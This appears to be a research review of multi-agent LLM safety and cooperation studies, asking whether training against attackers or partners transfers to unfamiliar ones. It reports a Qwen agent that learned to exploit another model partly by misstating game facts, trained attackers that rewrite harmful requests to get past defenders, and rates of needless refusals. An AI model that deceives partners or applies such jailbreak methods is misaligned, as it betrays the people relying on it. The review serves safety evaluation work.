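Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to cooperate without letting other agents exploit it. In one of their games, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The agents exchange messages, then each names the number of coins it wants. If their requests total more than ten, they split the coins in proportion to those requests. Two honest agents that always let the winner take all ten coins average 50 points each per round, while two that always ask for all ten average 27.5.

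Ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play drove Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to the greedy outcome. The researchers' method, Advantage Alignment, changes the credit that agent 1 receives for what it does in round $t$:

$$C_t^1 = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_k^1.$$

Here $A_t^1$ and $A_t^2$ measure how much better than usual the rest of the game goes for the agent and for its partner, $\gamma$ discounts distant rounds, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. The sum is positive if the agent has done well so far, and the agent then earns extra credit for helping its partner, whereas an agent that has done badly earns it for withholding help. The trained agents learned something close to tit-for-tat after practising with current and earlier versions of themselves.

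The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent and its own copy | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Trained agent and a cooperative agent | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Trained agent and a greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Cooperative agent and a greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |

The greedy agent took far more from the unconditional cooperator than from the trained agent. The cooperator and the greedy agent were trained with other methods, so this is held-out cross-play by Kang and colleagues' definition. However, all three agents were fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B, so they count as "same base model" on the scale of independence. The trained agent also took more than its share from the cooperator. This is harmless in a coin game, but an office agent with the same habit would treat colleagues worse when they didn't push back.

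For comparison, the researchers told an untrained Qwen2.5-7B to play tit-for-tat. It managed this in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't match the trained agents' cooperation in the two bargaining games.

### What pairing by seed leaves out

The trained agents came from eight runs with different random seeds, and Piche and colleagues always paired agents with the same seed number. A trained agent playing "itself" therefore played the agent from its own run. The 41.6 is an average of eight such self-play scores and includes no pairings between agents from different runs.

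Two of the eight runs ended up greedy. The average and its spread are consistent with six runs scoring about 46 points and two scoring 27.5. Self-play never pairs a cooperative agent with a greedy one, but 12 of the 28 possible pairs of different runs would. If those 12 pairs scored as badly as the trained and greedy agents in the table, the average over all 28 pairs would be about 38, even if the six cooperative agents scored as well with one another as with their own copies. Any private conventions would lower the average further.

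The paper also reports experiments with two OpenAI models. A new Qwen agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model whose weights stayed fixed, and learned to exploit the larger model, sometimes by misstating which hand wins. One run against GPT-5 nano, a closed model, gave a similar result. These experiments don't test the Advantage Alignment agents with unfamiliar partners, because neither OpenAI model played those agents in the results the paper reports.

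A new agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate because exploitation didn't bring it more reward. This is good evidence that the Advantage Alignment agent is hard to exploit at this game. The contrast with GPT-OSS-120B is less informative about the method, since GPT-OSS-120B had no practice at the game. Pairing both the trained and the untrained Qwen with GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano as partners would be an easy way to get a real cross-family result.

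The researchers also tried the method on a different focal model, Olmo 3 7B, with the settings they had used for Qwen. All three runs broke down and produced malformed text. This experiment, which the researchers describe as a test of transfer, checked whether the method works on another model, not whether the resulting agent is safe with another partner.

### Practising with varied partners

If practice with copies of itself teaches an agent habits that only suit copies, more varied partners might help. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that varied partners can change what agents learn. Their agents were small sequence models (networks that predict the next item in a series), not language models, and they learned only the prisoner's dilemma.

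Each agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with a simple fixed player. Each fixed player had five set probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers did not tell the agents which kind of opponent they faced. After training, the learning agents cooperated with one another. They defected if the researchers removed the fixed players, along with the pretraining on those players' games, or if the researchers told them who the opponent was.

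The researchers separately tested each of the three steps in the explanation. First, an agent that meets many unlabelled opponents has to work out from their moves how best to respond, so it learns to adapt within a single game. Second, an adaptable agent is open to extortion, because an opponent can make giving in the agent's best response. Third, when two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

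A new agent learned to take the larger share of the reward when it trained against an adaptable agent that was no longer being trained. Tests of safety training should therefore include a partner that tries to exploit the way the agent being tested adjusts to strangers.

The third step gives no evidence about unfamiliar partners, because the agents that ended up cooperating had trained with each other. The fixed players in the tests also came from the same five-number family as those in training. The study does support the claim that training with a mixture of unlabelled partners can turn self-interested learners from defection to cooperation, at least in this game.

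Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) focus on unseen partners in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*. They attribute failures with new partners to training that lets an agent get by on its partner's effort and never makes it prepare for a partner that departs from the expected behaviour. To address this, they reward strategies that still work when the partner deviates. They report reliable collaboration with varied, unseen partners on several tasks, one of which used language models.

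That is the right kind of partner, but the score measures success at a shared task. The idea is worth testing with a safety score, perhaps by having the office agent prepare for colleagues that forward requests carelessly or misreport an approval.

### Two agents that trained together

Safety studies more often train a whole team and then test the same team. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two agents based on Llama-3.1-8B. One answers the user, and the other reviews the answer. If the answer is unsafe or refuses without good reason, the reviewer sends feedback and the first agent revises the answer. The table shows averages over three sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

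| System | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained agent | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Untrained pair | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Pair with only the reviewer trained | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| Pair with both trained | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The training carried over to new requests. On one set of harmful requests from a source not used for training prompts, unsafe answers fell from 17.0% with the untrained pair to 6.2% with the trained one. The trained pair also refused few requests, so it did not become safe by refusing everything. But in all these tests, each agent worked with the partner it had trained with.

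There is a particular reason to wonder about other partners. Part of the reviewer's reward is

$$R_c(\text{revised answer}) - R_c(\text{first answer}),$$

where $R_c$ is 1 for an answer that is safe and doesn't refuse needlessly, and 0 otherwise. The reviewer thus gets credit only when its feedback changes what this particular partner does. It may have learned arguments that persuade Llama-3.1-8B and leave a Qwen model unmoved. On the other hand, the researchers saw it begin to write out an ideal answer for its partner to follow, and almost any model could use feedback like that.

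The full training reduced unsafe answers by 9.7 points. Training only the reviewer, with its partner left as Meta released it, reduced them by 8.3 points (third row of the table). A tester could easily replace that partner with a Qwen or Gemini model and compare the trained reviewer with the untrained one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work could train reviewers to help many different models.

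### When the attacker is a teammate

In *AdvEvo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained attackers and defenders at the same time. The attackers learned to rewrite harmful requests to get them past the defenders, who earned reward for staying safe and for solving their assigned problems. In the tests, teams of three defenders faced three published kinds of attack: a malicious profile for one team member, corrupted messages between members, and altered instructions from the user.

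The last two kinds of attack leave every agent's identity unchanged, so they test resistance to new text. The attack using a malicious team member is closer to a test with an unfamiliar partner. Under that attack, with every agent able to message every other, 33.7% of an untrained Qwen2.5-7B team's final answers were harmful, compared with none of a trained team's.

However, the malicious member was one of the team's own agents with a changed profile, so in the trained team it may also have had the safety training. The paper's second measure makes this more likely. The share of agents that behaved unsafely at any point fell from 43.1% to 2.6%, even though one agent in three was malicious. If the measure includes the malicious agent, that agent almost never behaved unsafely in the trained team, and the training may have made it less likely to attack as well as making the other agents more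 resistant. Testing both teams with the same untrained attacker would settle the question.

Training can also reduce a team's harmful final answers with little change in how many of its agents behave unsafely. When smaller agents, with 3 billion parameters, passed messages down a chain, training cut harmful final answers from 11.9% to 6.9%, but the share of agents that behaved unsafely fell only from 36.1% to 35.6%.

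In *Train Locally, Learn Together*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied teams that contain a bad member from the start. Each team had four agents running on Qwen3-8B, and in some teams one agent used a version with its refusals removed. Each agent trained its own copy of a small add-on to the model, and an optimisation method called ADMM repeatedly brought the copies back into agreement.

After training, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 42.8% to 25.2% in a chain of four agents with one compromised member, and from 52.8% to 26.4% when three agents reported to a fourth, compromised one. Refusals of harmless requests rose by four or five percentage points. Both teams were still less safe than an ordinary Qwen3-8B working alone, which complied with 17.0% of the harmful requests.

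The compromised agent trained along with the others, so the result shows that training can partly repair a team. It doesn't show whether the other three would resist a compromised partner that had no such training. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by swapping the untrained compromised model into one of the teams they had trained without a compromised member.

The method may also depend on every agent running the same model. When the agents in the chain trained separately and never reconciled their copies, the success rate fell only to 41.5%. But a company can't share an add-on with a customer's Gemini agent. The researchers list testing with diverse model families as future work.

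### A partner from outside the team

*Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same lead authors as *AdvEvo-MARL*, comes closer to testing with an unfamiliar partner, though almost incidentally. The researchers trained chains of three agents based on small Qwen2.5 models. The attacks in training came from a pool of prompts that the researchers repeatedly varied and recombined, keeping those that worked.

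The tests that involved images included an additional multimodal model that was easy to mislead. It answered first, and the three trained agents then decided in turn whether to agree. The scores cover only cases where the attack had succeeded against the first model, so they measure how often the trained agents let a harmful answer through.

| Reviewers | Test set | Before training | After training |
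|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | JailBreakV | 22.6% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | HarmBench, with images | 69% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | JailBreakV | 51.7% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench, with images | 76% | 68% |

Training improved safety in all four comparisons with a partner from outside the trained team. The untrained agents had the same roles and the same kind of first answer, so the gains can be credited to training. However, three of the four gains are below ten points, and HarmBench has only 110 requests with images, so chance could account for some of the differences.

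These figures don't establish a transfer gap, because the trained agents didn't also review answers from a familiar model. The agents' role changed too. Each did part of a job in training, but in these tests they all judged someone else's answer. A smaller gain than in training could come from the new partner, the new role or the images.

Improving safety did not reduce ability in this study. On 100 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 43% to 48% for teams of the smaller model and from 57% to 60% for teams of the larger one.

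### New defenders and new attackers

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an attacker tested on unfamiliar defenders and for a defender tested against unfamiliar attackers, but only the attacker result crosses model families. That result can be mistaken for evidence that the defender holds up against unfamiliar attackers.

In one study, researchers alternately trained two separate models, an attacker and a defender. With the attacker fixed, the defender learned to refuse harmful requests the attacker had rewritten and to answer harmless ones. The attacker then learned to get past the fixed defender. After training, the researchers had an attacker rewrite each of 600 harmful requests once and recorded how often the defender complied. GPT-4o judged the answers, while a different model had supplied the reward during training.

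| Defender | Untrained attacker succeeds | Trained attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.8% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7% | 31.3% |
| Trained defender, based on Qwen2.5-7B | 10.5% | 9.0% |

The first four rows show that the attacker's skill carries over to other model families. This is bad for defenders in general, but it doesn't show how well the trained defender performs. The first and last rows do, by comparing Qwen2.5-7B before and after training, against the attacker it trained with and against an untrained Qwen2.5-7B.

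The transfer gap can be calculated from the four scores in these two rows. Training raised the safety score by 49.0 points against the familiar attacker and by 26.8 against the untrained one, a gap of 22.2 points. The trained defender's scores alone, 91.0% and 89.5%, would have suggested almost no gap. At least 11.7 of the 22.2 points were unavoidable, because the untrained defender could gain only 37.3 points against the weaker, untrained attacker. But the gain against the familiar attacker was also larger as a share of the possible gain (84% against 72%) and in log-odds (2.64 against 1.62).

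The training probably worked best against the attacker used in training, but it also removed nearly three-quarters of the other attacker's successes. Both attackers are Qwen2.5-7B models, so this tested the training against a closely related model. The experiment already included Llama, Mistral and Gemini as defenders. Having them attack Qwen2.5-7B before and after its training would have supplied the missing results most relevant to unfamiliar partners.

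Two further experiments offer limited evidence about stronger attackers. Wen and colleagues ran five automated attack methods against the defender, three of which used an untrained Qwen2.5-7B to write the attacks. Without the training, these methods succeeded on 44% to 75% of requests, depending on the method. The training lowered every method's success rate, but the most effective still succeeded 54.7% of the time.

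The other experiment was the paper's closest test of a capable, unfamiliar attacker. It used a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, which carried out plans written by GPT-4o over up to three turns. The training cut the success rate of individual plans by only 7.7 points, from 50.7% to 43.0%, and at least one of ten plans still worked for 85.4% of the harmful requests. The small gain should not be attributed entirely to unfamiliarity, because the attacker was also more capable and could respond to refusals, and the experiment included no familiar attacker of the same strength for comparison.

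Wen and colleagues also trained a Llama-3.1-8B defender. After the training, the success rates of three attack methods run by Qwen2.5-7B fell from 37.2% to 20.9%, from 45.9% to 24.7%, and from 59.7% to 26.6%. This is a cross-family test only if the defender trained against a Llama attacker rather than a Qwen one.

### A guarantee that assumes transfer

The *MAGIC* paper contains a theorem that appears to cover every possible attacker. If training reaches its ideal end point, and a safe refusal is always available, the defender gives a safe response to any prompt whatever. The ideal end point requires the defender's strategy $\pi_D^*$ to satisfy

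$$\pi_D^*(\cdot \mid y_A) \in \arg\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_D \sim \pi_D}\big[r_D(y_A, y_D)\big] \quad \text{for every prompt } y_A,$$

where $y_D$ is the defender's response and $r_D$ its reward, which is negative when the response is unsafe.

For any prompt, refusing earns at least zero, so the best response also earns at least zero and is therefore safe. This proof assumes that the defender gives its best response to every prompt. Real training improves the defender's responses only to prompts that its attacker writes, and its responses to a stranger's prompts depend on how well that training generalises. The theorem therefore assumes what a test with unfamiliar partners is meant to find out. The researchers say that their training only approximates the ideal, and the success rates above show how far it fell short.

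Their comparison of training methods is more useful in practice. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the full method cut the success rate from 70.1% to 19.8%. Training against a fixed attacker, one that never learned, and training on plain harmful requests with no attacker both cut it to 12.7%, so the full method ranks last of the three on safety scores alone. But the defender trained without an attacker accepted only 49.6% of harmless requests written to look suspicious, compared with 96.8% for the full method. The defender trained against the fixed attacker accepted 91.6% of those, but only 81.2% of a second set of harmless requests, compared with 94.5% for the full method.

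*AdvEvo-MARL* found the opposite effect on safety. Its defenders did better when their attackers kept learning than when the attacks came from a fixed pool. In tests with a malicious team member, the attack success rate was about 12 percentage points lower. It is still unclear whether training with an adaptive partner makes an agent safer with unfamiliar ones, because both studies tested mainly with partners related to those used in training.

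### Instructions in place of training

Developers can also change an agent's behaviour without training it, by rewriting its instructions. *The Alignment Waltz* used instructions alone to make one ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B answer requests and another review the answers, which halved both unsafe answers and needless refusals. But the untrained reviewer interfered too often, sending feedback on 42.6% of everyday requests that had nothing to do with safety, compared with 6.7% after training.

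Instructions are quicker than training to test for transfer, because a tester can paste the same text into a Qwen, Llama or Gemini agent and fill a cross-play matrix in an afternoon, with the original instructions as the untrained baseline. Jain and colleagues made a start with their extra paragraph for defenders, whose effect varied considerably between the three models that received it. As with training, the test needs partners that the developer didn't use while writing the instructions.

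### The studies side by side

The table gives one main result from each experiment. Percentages are rates of harm or successful attack unless otherwise noted. The last column gives the strongest conclusion about partners that the result supports. *Loyal Agents* went further than any of these studies by testing against an opponent from another developer.

| Study | Trained agent | Partners in training | Partners in the test | Comparison | Result | What it supports |
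|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment (Piche and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | Current and earlier copies | Greedy agent on the same base model | An always-cooperative agent | 26.2 points instead of 17.5 | The agent resists exploitation by a relative |
| Mixed opponents (Weis and colleagues) | Small sequence model, not a language model | Other learners and random fixed players | Other learners from training | Training without fixed players | Cooperation instead of defection | Varied partners can change what agents learn |
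| WaltzRL (Zhang and colleagues) | Two Llama-3.1-8B agents | Each other | Each other | The untrained pair | 13.4% → 3.7% | The training works on new requests |
| *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan and colleagues) | Team of Qwen2.5-7B agents | Teammates and learning attackers | The same team, with one malicious profile | The untrained team | 33.7% → 0% | The team resists a new kind of attack from within |
| *Evo-MARL* (Pan and colleagues) | Three Qwen2.5-1.5B agents | Each other, with evolving attack prompts | An added multimodal model | Untrained agents in the same seats | 69% → 48% | The training helps with one partner from outside the team |
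| ADMM training (Chen and colleagues) | Four Qwen3-8B agents, one with refusals removed | Each other | Each other | The untrained team | 42.8% → 25.2% | Training can partly repair a team with an unsafe member |
| *MAGIC*, defender (Wen and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | An attacker that learned alongside it | An untrained Qwen2.5-7B attacker | The untrained defender | 37.3% → 10.5% | The training helps against a relative of the training attacker |
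| *MAGIC*, attacker (Wen and colleagues) | Attacker based on Qwen2.5-7B | The defender above | Gemini 2.5 Flash as defender | The untrained attacker | 24.7% → 31.3% | Learned attacks carry over to another family |
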